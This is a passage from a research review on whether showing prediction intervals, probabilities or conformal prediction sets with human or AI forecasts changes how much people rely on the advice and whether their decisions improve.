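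In a second small experiment, showing an interval had no benefit, and another display reduced reliance. Leffrang and Müller (2021), in *Should I Follow this Model?*, asked 79 first-year students to forecast how many hospital beds COVID-19 patients would occupy in 7, 14 and 21 days. The students saw data from nine unnamed countries, the first three for practice. After making their own forecasts, they saw a model's forecast as a single line, a line with a shaded 95% band, or a line with twenty other possible paths drawn from the model.

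The shaded band made no detectable difference, but the estimate was imprecise. Final forecasts could typically have been anywhere from about 22% closer to the model to 26% further away with the band than with the single line. They were about 45% further away with the twenty paths than with the single line. Leffrang and Müller had expected both displays to increase agreement with the model, and they suggest that people follow a model less when its uncertainty is more conspicuous.

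The twenty paths may have made students too cautious. The model's median error was 10.9, compared with 17.7 for the students' first forecasts, so following it would usually have helped. But the model also made some very large errors, which brought its average error slightly above the students'. If the paths spread out most in those cases, it would have been sensible to ignore the model there. The reported averages do not show whether students were cautious in the right cases.

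### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Advisers often fear that people will ignore them if they admit uncertainty, and some experiments support this. They have found that people prefer advisers who give more precise estimates and take confidence as a sign of knowledge, at least when they cannot easily check accuracy. Other experiments have found that scientists who give a range do not lose people's trust and sometimes gain it.

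*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) is the largest test of whether people follow such advice, with 12 studies and 17,615 participants. Ten studies were about basketball, baseball and American football games, one was about deaths from COVID-19, and one was about the preferences of people in an earlier survey. Participants first made their own prediction, then saw the best guess of a statistical model or, in two studies, a human adviser. At least half also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of 30 to 60 points, with a best guess of 45. Gaertig and Simmons call these ranges confidence intervals, but for the games and the deaths they are prediction intervals in the sense used here.

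In most of the studies, participants chose whether their own prediction or the adviser's would determine their bonus. In 11 of the 12, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval, and in seven the difference was statistically significant. The effect was small, about three percentage points on average in the sports studies. A selection of the results:

| Study | Measure | Best guess only | With interval |
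|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball, one choice for all games | People who chose the model | 10.4% | 17.5% |
| Baseball, first study | Choices of the model | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Baseball, random advice | Choices of the adviser | 31.1% | 35.4% |
| American football, largest study | Choices of the model | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| COVID-19 deaths | Weight of advice | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Survey preferences, 75% interval | Choices of the adviser | 34.8% | 40.6% |
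| Survey preferences, 95% interval | Choices of the adviser | 34.8% | 40.8% |

The first baseball study was the only one in which people followed the advice less when it came with an interval, and that difference was not significant. In the survey study, participants also rated the adviser's predictions as more accurate when they came with an interval, although the best guesses were identical. The average rating on a nine-point scale was 5.4 without an interval, 5.7 with the 75% interval and 5.8 with the 95% interval. This may be because an adviser who gives a reasonable range seems more competent. Information about the adviser's earlier predictions did not change the effect.

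Most of the advice was good and most people used it too little, so it usually helped that intervals made them rely on it more. But in one baseball study, an interval also made people rely more on an adviser whose guesses were random, when they would have done better to trust themselves. Another baseball study compared random advice with good advice and found no sign that the interval's effect differed between them. An unscrupulous supplier could therefore gain influence by putting an interval around a worthless prediction.

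The effect of intervals on trust may also depend on how mentally demanding the task is. Leffrang and Müller cite an earlier experiment on predicting water pipe failures, in which intervals raised people's reported trust when the task was easy and lowered it when the task was demanding.

### When trust and use move apart

Asking people how much they trust advice is a poor substitute for observing whether they follow it. *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which online participants ran an imaginary bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order. Demand varied between 450 and 550 loaves for some participants and between 50 and 950 for the others. For 30 rounds, 516 participants could replace their own order with one recommended by an AI system.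 They saw no prediction intervals and learned how uncertain demand was only by watching it.

| | Steady demand | Variable demand |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which people took the AI order | 37.5% | 48.3% |
| Trust in AI afterwards, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Participants who faced variable demand used the system more but trusted it less. They had more to gain from its advice because variable demand made their own orders worse. Taking every recommendation could have raised their profits by about 27%, compared with about 3% for participants who faced steady demand. But the advice also looked wrong more often afterwards when demand was variable. Altintas and colleagues suspect that participants judged it by how close it came to each day's demand, although it was designed to maximise profit over many days. Participants who faced variable demand also used the system less as the rounds went on,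 and by the end the fitted model shows no difference in use between the two groups.

Trust can also rise without a clear change in how often people follow the advice. Participants who could compare the system's running profit with their own had an average trust score of 4.8, against 4.1 for those who received only the recommendations. The two groups took the AI order in 48% and 45% of rounds, not a significant difference. Findings on variable conditions conflict. Altintas and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Dietvorst and Bharti, which found that people resist algorithms more when outcomes are less predictable.

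A hospital that asks its staff how much they trust a new display of intervals could therefore be misled. Staff might report less trust because the intervals make them more aware of errors, but still use the predictions more.

### Why adding an interval and widening it can have opposite effects

The findings conflict less than they seem to because the studies made different comparisons. Gaertig and Simmons compared advice that included an interval with advice that didn't, while Holstein and colleagues compared wide intervals with narrow ones.

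People who see only a best guess still have some idea of how far off it could be. In the weather experiments, those who saw a single temperature expected a wider range of outcomes than those who saw an interval. An interval should therefore make advice seem more reliable if it is narrower than people expected, and less reliable if it is wider. If so, adding an interval can increase reliance even though widening it reduces reliance. None of these experiments measured expectations and reliance together, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

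The survey study found no difference between 75% and 95% intervals, but both described the same uncertainty at different confidence levels. A sensible reader therefore had no reason to follow the best guess less when the interval was wider, so the result doesn't show that people ignore width. In Holstein and colleagues' first experiment, by contrast, the midpoint of a wider interval was further from the true price.

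The experiments also differed in whether each participant saw intervals of different widths. In the sports studies, every game came with an interval of the same width, such as 15 points either side. In the house-price experiments, people saw narrow and wide intervals one after another, which made a wide one easy to recognise. Users of the simplest split conformal method would not be able to compare widths, because it gives every case the same margin.

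A further part of the explanation is whether the first estimate falls inside the interval. Gaertig and Simmons divided their data this way in an exploratory analysis. For COVID-19 deaths, the average weights were:

| First estimate | Best guess only | With interval |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the interval | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Outside the interval | 0.49 | 0.56 |

An interval can lead people to rely less on the advice if it contains their first estimate, which they may find reassuring, and more if it excludes it. About 76% of first estimates were outside the interval, so average reliance rose. If the interval had contained 80% of them and the weights in the table had stayed the same, adding it would have lowered the average weight from about 0.44 to 0.41. In the largest football study, however, an interval increased reliance even among people whose estimate was inside it.

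How people react to a range may also depend on what is being predicted. Rude, Fox and Hershfield, in *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, asked 199 people in June 2023 to judge others who had given the total score of a basketball game, either as one number or as a range. People rated narrower answers more highly when the game had already taken place, but preferred ranges of medium width when it was due to be played that evening. Across three other scenarios, including investments and climate projections, people who thought the outcome more random preferred ranges more strongly. Gaertig and Simmons studied mostly future events, where a range is natural. A user who thinks of a house's value as a fact that an expert should know might react worse to a range. But these were ratings of people's credibility, so they do not show whether anyone would follow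 the advice.

### Whether people stop at the right level

When wider intervals go with larger errors, people should rely less on the advice, but a fall in reliance does not show that they give it the right weight. In Holstein and colleagues' first experiment, the midpoint was 45% away from the true price when the uncertainty was 60%. By the formula for the best weight, a participant whose own estimates were typically 80% off should then have given the midpoint a weight of about 0.76, and one whose estimates were typically 20% off should have given it about 0.16. The fitted average weights were between 0.57 and 0.67 for first estimates outside the interval, which would be slightly too low for the first participant and far too high for the second.

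This comparison is rough, because a first estimate outside a very wide interval is likely to be a bad one, which justifies moving further toward the advice. We would need to know how accurate the participants were on their own to work out how much weight the advice deserved. Holstein and colleagues did not examine whether reliance was appropriate or improved the estimates, and they list this as a limitation.

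Average reliance can also change without people becoming better at telling good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested displays that broke AI advice down by type of input, explained it, or did both. When the display did both, the share of decisions in which people followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. The gain came from people following the AI system more often, not from recognising its errors. Across the displays, people rejected correct advice in 20.8% of cases and wrong advice in only 9.7%. None of the displays used intervals, but the same problem could arise with them. If a wide interval makes a manager reject good and bad predictions equally often, her reliance will fall without becoming more selective.

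An experiment can separate the two only if it records each person's first estimate, the advice, the revised estimate and the actual outcome, and then compares the weight each person gave the advice with the weight that would have produced the smallest errors. Most of the experiments described here had the outcomes but mainly reported how far people moved their estimates.

In *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice*, a trial registered in August 2026, Nguyen (2026) plans to test how uncertainty about an AI system's overall accuracy affects reliance on its advice. The 300 participants will estimate the calories in photographed meals with the system's help. One group will read that the system was accurate in 80 of 100 test cases, another that it was accurate in 65 to 95 of 100, and a smaller group will read nothing about accuracy. Because the range is centered on 80, any difference in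 reliance between the first two groups should come from the vagueness. Nguyen predicts that the range will lower reliance among people who dislike unknown odds and raise it among people who like them.

This range describes the system's general record, so the trial will not show how people respond to wide intervals for individual cases. The registry lists the trial as "in development", with an end date of 31 December 2026, and gives no results. Nguyen warns that the trial is large enough to detect the predicted pattern but not to rule it out.

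## Whether intervals lead to better decisions

An interval can change how much people rely on advice without improving their decisions. Whether it seems to improve them also depends on what the researcher compares it with. If the bed manager plans better with "6 days, 90% interval 3.6 to 8.4 days" than with no system, the whole improvement may come from the 6-day estimate. To find out what the range adds, a researcher has to compare the estimate with and without it. To find out whether the hospital should show a range, a probability or a chart, the researcher has to compare those displays with one another. A claim that showing uncertainty helps can rest on any of these comparisons, and a good result in one is only weak evidence about the others.

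### Production plans when errors have unequal costs

In theory, production planning is an ideal use for intervals, because the best quantity to produce is a quantile of the demand distribution and depends on its spread. Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson (2010), in *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?*, tested whether people get this benefit. Participants received a point forecast, a 50% prediction interval or a 95% prediction interval, and decided how many units of various products to make for the following week. Each missing unit cost either twice or half as much as a surplus one.

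The intervals did not improve the decisions, and they made participants less likely to respond appropriately to the unequal costs. The second result is striking because unequal costs are the main reason a planner needs to know the spread. If producing too much costs the same as producing too little, and forecast errors are symmetrical, she should produce the forecast amount however uncertain it is.

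One plausible reason is that an interval doesn't show the planner which value in it to choose. If a missing unit costs twice as much as a surplus one and forecast errors follow a bell curve, the best output is 64% of the way from the forecast to the upper end of a 50% interval, but only 22% of the way for a 95% interval. Few people could work that out in their heads. A planner who sees only a point forecast has an easier task, because she can add a bit to it to allow for expensive shortages.

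Goodwin and colleagues suggested a simple rule of thumb for using intervals, and found that applying it to 85% intervals would give nearly optimal decisions. A planner could, for example, average the two ends of the interval, counting the end on the side of the more expensive error twice. For the earlier product with a forecast of 100, the 85% interval is about 71 to 129, so this average is (2 × 129 + 71) / 3, or about 110, close to the best output of about 109. The planner still has to know the rule, which the interval alone does not provide.

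Intervals did improve decisions in the weather experiments, perhaps because people deciding on a freeze warning only had to check whether the freezing point was inside the range. The production planner has to choose a quantity within the range, which takes some calculation.

A later experiment shows how the extremes of a range can distort the best guess. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students 20 weeks of sales figures for six phones and tablets. The figures varied randomly around 125 units a week, so 125 was the best forecast for every product. Some students also read a short best-case story and a short worst-case story about each product.

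| Information | Average distance of forecasts from 125 |
|---|---|
| Sales figures only | 16.9 units |
| Sales figures and mild stories | 24.3 units |
| Sales figures and extreme stories | 23.4 units |

Students who read the stories also made production decisions further from the best ones. The analysis suggested that students believed whichever story matched the latest week's sales. After a week of high sales, for example, the optimistic story seemed right, so they discounted the pessimistic one and overreacted to a random fluctuation.

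The stories also didn't make students more aware of uncertainty. The students' stated confidence implied that weekly demand had a standard deviation of about 5 or 6 units, when the true figure was 12.5 for some products and 25 for others. An interval has no story attached, so people may treat its ends differently. But a bed manager who has just seen two patients overstay could focus on the 8.4 days in much the same way.

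### Adding a probability to an AI system's answer

Experiments with AI advice have been more encouraging, although most concern categories and probabilities. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) has the clearest comparison between showing uncertainty and showing a plain prediction. In its first experiment, 445 people recruited online each made 40 two-way judgements about individuals described in public datasets, such as whether a student would pass a course. One group had no help, another saw an AI prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. The AI was right in 76% to 88% of cases, depending on the dataset.

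Showing people the prediction alone made them much more accurate. Also showing its uncertainty improved accuracy further, but by less, and this additional gain was only just significant (p = 0.049). People's confidence also matched their accuracy better when they saw the uncertainty, and they took no longer to answer.

It is not obvious why showing uncertainty should help in this task, because there are only two answers, both errors are equally bad, and the participants had no information that the AI system lacked. The best policy is to accept every prediction, whether the system gives it a probability of 55% or 95%. Seeing the uncertainty can help only people who would otherwise overrule predictions the system is more certain of, by steering them towards the least certain ones, where overruling reduces their accuracy least. Only 2 of the 150 participants who saw predictions alone and 7 of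 the 148 who also saw the uncertainty beat the system.

The uncertainty estimates may also have been better than a working system could provide. The researchers made 100 slightly altered copies of each case and recorded how the model's probability varied across them. They used the true answers to check the quality of these estimates before showing them to anyone. Marusich and colleagues state that they did not design the method for real use, where nobody knows the answers in advance, and that poorer estimates might not help.

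In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in 32 photographs. Participants first chose from six labels without help. They then saw the same labels in an order based on the AI system's ranking and could change their answer. About half also saw the probability of each label, with a coloured bar.

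| | All images | Plants | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without help | 36% | 27% | 48% |
| People with the ranked list | 52% | 46% | 59% |
| People with the ranked list and probabilities | 57% | 53% | 63% |
| AI system's first choice | 59% | 58% | 62% |

The list accounted for most of the improvement and the probabilities for a smaller part. As in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, showing uncertainty brought people closer to the system's accuracy. Overall, they would still have done slightly better by always choosing the system's first label.

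The probabilities significantly improved accuracy on plants but not on animals. Participants rated their knowledge of plants at 2.0 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.4 for animals, so they may have relied on the probabilities more for plants.

For animals, the effect on confidence depended on how much people thought they knew. In the fitted model, showing probabilities raised confidence by about 12 percentage points among people who rated their knowledge at 1, left it unchanged at 4, and lowered it by about 8 points at 6. Subramanian and colleagues see showing probabilities as a way to reduce overconfidence. That is reasonable, because people who claimed more knowledge were consistently more confident but not consistently more accurate. However, participants rated their own knowledge, and the sample may not have included any real experts.

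### Comparing one display of uncertainty with another

In a second experiment with 600 people, Marusich and colleagues showed everyone the uncertainty and varied only its form. Some participants saw a single probability, and others saw how the probability varied across the altered copies. The researchers drew each version either as a needle on a dial or as a set of dots. Neither the amount of detail (p = 0.60) nor the style of drawing (p = 0.69) made a significant difference, although the researchers had expected the more detailed displays to work better.

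This result makes sense because a person making a two-way choice with equal stakes and no further information needs to know only which answer is more likely. The factory planner also needs to know about the spread, so the result is only weak evidence that the form of an interval for demand or length of stay makes no difference.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) tested a task with more options. The 104 participants, about half of them students, acted as customer service staff at a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters. For each of ten emails, they chose one of eight prepared replies that an AI system had ranked. One group saw a decimal number beside each reply, such as 0.57, and the other saw a green, yellow or red traffic light.

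Across the ten emails, 92% of answers were correct with numbers and 91% with lights. The groups differed significantly on three emails. The group with numbers did better on two of them (51 of 53 people correct against 41 of 51, and 51 of 53 against 43 of 51), and the group with lights did better on the other (45 of 51 against 35 of 53). With ten emails tested, some differences could easily arise by chance, and none of the three would remain significant after the simplest standard correction for multiple comparisons.

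Markus and colleagues' explanation is still useful to designers. When the system's first choice was wrong, the correct reply ranked second. In one such email, the top two replies scored 0.57 and 0.43. Both got a yellow light, so people had to read them and decide, whereas the numbers made the wrong reply look better. In another, the scores were 0.50 and 0.24, and the second reply got a red light although it was correct. Traffic lights therefore hide some differences and exaggerate others, depending on where the designer sets the boundaries.

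The two groups found the work about equally demanding. Both saw some form of uncertainty, so the experiment cannot show whether either display was better than a plain ranking.

### Prediction sets that people are free to ignore

The restricted-choice experiments forced people to choose from a prediction set, but a set would more often serve as advice. In 2025, Hullman and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear how sets affect decisions compared with other displays of uncertainty. Two large experiments from 2024 seem to have conflicting results.

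*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports the more favourable result. Members of the public did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence, for example as a company or a sports team. Some people worked alone, some saw the model's three most likely labels, and some saw a conformal prediction set, which was short when the model was confident and longer when it was not. Each of the nine groups had 50 people.

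The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list so that any advantage of the conformal sets would come from their varying size. People with conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people with three labels in all three tasks. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. It fell to 56.9% when the researchers repeated that task with conformal sets that had the same target coverage but averaged 2.77 labels instead of 2.49. Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single label.

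The comparison does not show that a set is better than a single prediction, because no group received a single prediction. It also put the three-label list at a disadvantage. Neither the list nor the conformal set showed the model's ranking or scores, so people who saw three labels couldn't tell which one the model ranked highest. A conformal set with only one label does show this. Part of the conformal sets' advantage may therefore come from showing people the model's best guess.

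In two of the three tasks, the model's best guess was also more accurate than the people who saw the sets. On the emotion task, it was right about 67% of the time, while they were right 59% of the time. People who had to choose one answer would have been more accurate if they had seen the model's best guess and accepted it.

The display also overstated what conformal prediction guarantees. It told participants, for example, that there was a 92% probability that the answer was one of the labels shown. The 92% was an average over all comments, and Cresswell and colleagues warn that it may not hold for cases with large sets. Participants apparently took the figure seriously, since they chose a label from the set 92% of the time in the emotion task. Matching the figure helps only if the set lacked the correct label in most of the 8% of cases where they chose a label outside it.

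Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared conformal prediction sets with other forms of AI advice and with no advice. Their 600 participants each labelled 16 photographs, using a search tool to choose from 1,000 possible labels. One group had no AI advice. The other groups saw either the model's top label with its score, its top ten labels with their scores, or a conformal set in order of likelihood but without scores. The researchers altered 12 of the 16 photographs with heavy blur, snow or frost, which made them unlike the images used for training and calibration.

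Averaged over all the photographs, accuracy was 41% without advice, 63% with one label, 64% with ten and 66% with a set. Sets therefore improved accuracy by 25 percentage points over no advice, but by only 3 over a single label. These averages depend on the researchers' mix of images, and the results for different kinds of image went in opposite directions.

Prediction sets made people less accurate when the model's top label was already correct, because the extra labels gave them more wrong answers to choose from. For altered photographs that were still easy for the model, its top label was correct every time. People who saw only that label scored 89.6%, people who saw ten labels scored 85.7%, and people who saw a prediction set scored 79.5%.

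On hard, unaltered photographs, people's scores depended on the length of the set. People scored about 74% with sets that averaged 8 labels, 65% with ten labels and 56% with one, though these estimates were imprecise and their ranges overlapped. With sets that averaged about 52 labels, they scored 53%.

Sets had their clearest advantage over the other displays on hard, altered photographs, where the model's top label was almost always wrong:

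| Advice shown | Advice included the right label, shorter sets | People correct, shorter sets | Advice included the right label, longer sets | People correct, longer sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
| One label | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
| Ten labels | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

The sets helped people considerably on the group of photographs where they were shorter, averaging 30 labels. On the group where they averaged 91 labels, people did no better with the sets than with no advice, though the other displays made them do worse. Each group contained only ten photographs, so the exact figures could change with a different selection. Heavily altering the photographs removes the conformal guarantee. The sets kept 90% coverage on these photographs because they grew so long, but the researchers found that coverage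 was usually nearer 80%.

Participants overestimated what the advice was worth to them. People who had used sets offered an average of $1.78 when asked what they would pay for the same display in another round, but the sets had raised their expected earnings by about $0.98. The other two groups overestimated by similar amounts.

### Why the two experiments disagree

In both experiments, short sets were more useful than long ones. The results differ mostly because the sets varied in length and the researchers compared them with different alternatives.

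| | Cresswell and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible labels | 10 or 20 | 1,000 |
| Average length of sets | 1.7 to 2.5 labels | 2.6 to 91 labels, depending on the kind of image |
| Alternative advice | Three labels, without order or scores | One or ten labels, with scores |
| Cases | Similar to the calibration data | Three quarters altered |

Most people can check two or three labels properly, but they are unlikely to check 91 and may stop at the first one that looks plausible. When people using prediction sets mislabeled hard, unaltered photographs, the right label had been in the set 60% of the time.

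Sets may also slow people down, though the evidence is mixed. In the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues, people with sets were clearly faster than the other groups at classifying names, but people without advice were fastest at recognising emotions. Participants in the other experiment took slightly longer with sets or ten labels than with one label or none. Short sets save time by narrowing the search, but this benefit shrinks as sets get longer because people have to search the set too.

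The participants were ordinary people looking at everyday objects and sentences, and they could sometimes recognise what the model could not. Experts might benefit more or less from a list of possible answers than these participants did. A specialist might find the right diagnosis in a long list much faster than a beginner because she can quickly dismiss most of it. She might also gain less from the list because she has already thought of everything on it.

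### Evidence from working professionals

None of the AI experiments described so far in this section recruited specialists in the task. About half the participants in the customer service experiment had jobs, but they were only playing the role of support staff. Two other studies did test professionals, but their results, though relevant, are incomplete.

For *Approaches to Displaying Information to Assist Decisions under Uncertainty* (2012), Kreye, Goh and colleagues recruited cost estimators from the aerospace and defence industries at a one-day conference. The estimators saw an invented history of a raw material's monthly cost, with minimum, medium and maximum forecasts. One group saw the forecasts as three trend points, another as a bar chart, and a third as a fan diagram, which shows the possible values spreading out over time. The estimators then predicted the cost several years ahead,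 as either a single figure or a range.

The fan diagram prompted 75% of its users to consider uncertainty, and Kreye and colleagues judged it the most suitable of the three displays. It worked even for people who had never used one. But the professionals tended to reduce a range of outcomes to a single figure. If production planners do the same, that would help explain why intervals did not improve their decisions. The study measured whether people considered uncertainty, which is only one step towards making a good decision.

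The late 2024 test of coarser advice with 149 loan specialists provides better evidence about decisions, because the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. The specialists did not do significantly better with the AI system's full score than with no advice, but that score concerned the chance of repayment and came without an interval. Neither study measured whether professionals made better decisions when an AI prediction came with an interval than when it came without one, which a hospital choosing between the two displays would need to know.

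### A field trial with a million parcels

A Chinese parcel-tracking platform has tested ranges on a far larger scale. *AI Predictions, Strategic Disclosure, and Optimal Coarse Bracketing* (Han, Li and Yi, 2026) describes a registered randomised trial with about a million planned units, each of them one shipment tracked from one device on one platform. When someone first looked up a parcel, the system randomly selected whether to show a predicted delivery time and, if so, whether to give a window of thirty minutes, one hour, six hours or a whole day.

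Under the plan, about a quarter of the units would get no prediction, a quarter would get one from a traditional model, and half would get one of two versions of an AI prediction. Some people who saw an AI prediction also saw when the parcel should reach places along its route. Users could change the width of the window from 3 to 12 May 2026, so that period shows which widths they prefer. They could not change it from 13 May to 1 June, which makes that period a cleaner test of the effect of width.

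The registry entry, last updated on 2 September 2026, lists the trial as ongoing and contains no results. The trial's planned end date was 1 December 2026.

The results will have limited bearing on whether users make better decisions. The main outcomes are users' ratings and complaints, how often they check the same parcel again, and how precise a window they choose. Someone who checks less often may have planned her day well or given up on the prediction. The platform's interests may also differ from the user's. The researchers want to know whether vaguer windows make people check more often, and how the choice of window affects short-run revenue and long-run customer loyalty.

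The windows are also not prediction intervals in the usual sense, because they have no stated coverage. A prediction interval is wider when the case is harder to predict, but here chance decides the width. Suppose that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four hours and that each window is centred on the prediction:

| Window | Parcels that arrive within it |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5% |
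| 1 hour | 10% |
| 6 hours | 55% |
| 1 day | 99.7% |

A customer who sees a 30-minute window would probably assume that the platform can predict her delivery that precisely. If she is then disappointed, her satisfaction score will reflect her reaction to false precision rather than to an honest statement of the odds. The researchers kept delivery records until 10 June, so they should be able to calculate how often parcels arrived within each kind of window. Publishing those figures would make the satisfaction scores much easier to interpret.

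### Why accuracy after the fact can mislead

Most of the AI experiments counted correct answers. This is a fair measure when all errors are equally bad, as they were for people paid a fixed bonus per photograph. But when some errors are much worse than others, the best decision is often one that will probably be counted as wrong, so the number of correct answers is a poor measure.

Take the factory product with a forecast of 100 units and an 80% interval of 74 to 126. A missing unit costs €9 and a surplus unit €1, so the best output is 126. Compare a planner who makes 126 every week with one who always makes 100:

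| Output | Average distance from demand | Average weekly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 units | €81 |
| 126 | 28 units | €36 |

The planner who makes 126 misses actual demand by much more on average, but she costs the factory less than half as much. She has goods left over in nine weeks out of ten, so a supervisor who reviewed each week separately would usually find that she had made too much and might tell her to cut output.

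The same problem arises with diagnoses. If missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should order further tests for patients with a 2% risk, even though 98 in 100 of them will turn out to be healthy. She would make a far higher share of correct calls if she sent them all home and missed the two who have cancer.

Researchers who score people only on accuracy could therefore conclude that intervals make decisions worse when people are using them well. They could also miss the main benefit that theory predicts, that people who know the spread can move away from the best guess when one error has worse consequences than the other. The errors in the 2010 production experiment did have unequal consequences, so its negative result is more troubling for advocates of intervals than another null result on labelling photographs would be.

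The remedy is to score decisions by the losses they actually cause, averaged over many cases. *Mincer–Zarnowitz quantile and expectile regressions for forecast evaluations under asymmetric loss functions* similarly argues that if a forecaster has deliberately leaned towards the less harmful error, evaluators should use a measure that weights errors in the same unequal way, instead of the usual average errors.

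People's own judgements after the event can't show whether an interval led to a better decision, because of the boundary effect that Teigen and colleagues found, in which people count any outcome inside the range as a success. By that standard, an interval of 74 to 126 is equally successful whether demand turns out to be 75 or 125. But for the planner who made 100 units, demand of 75 leaves 25 surplus units at a cost of €25, while demand of 125 leaves a shortage of 25 units at a cost of €225.
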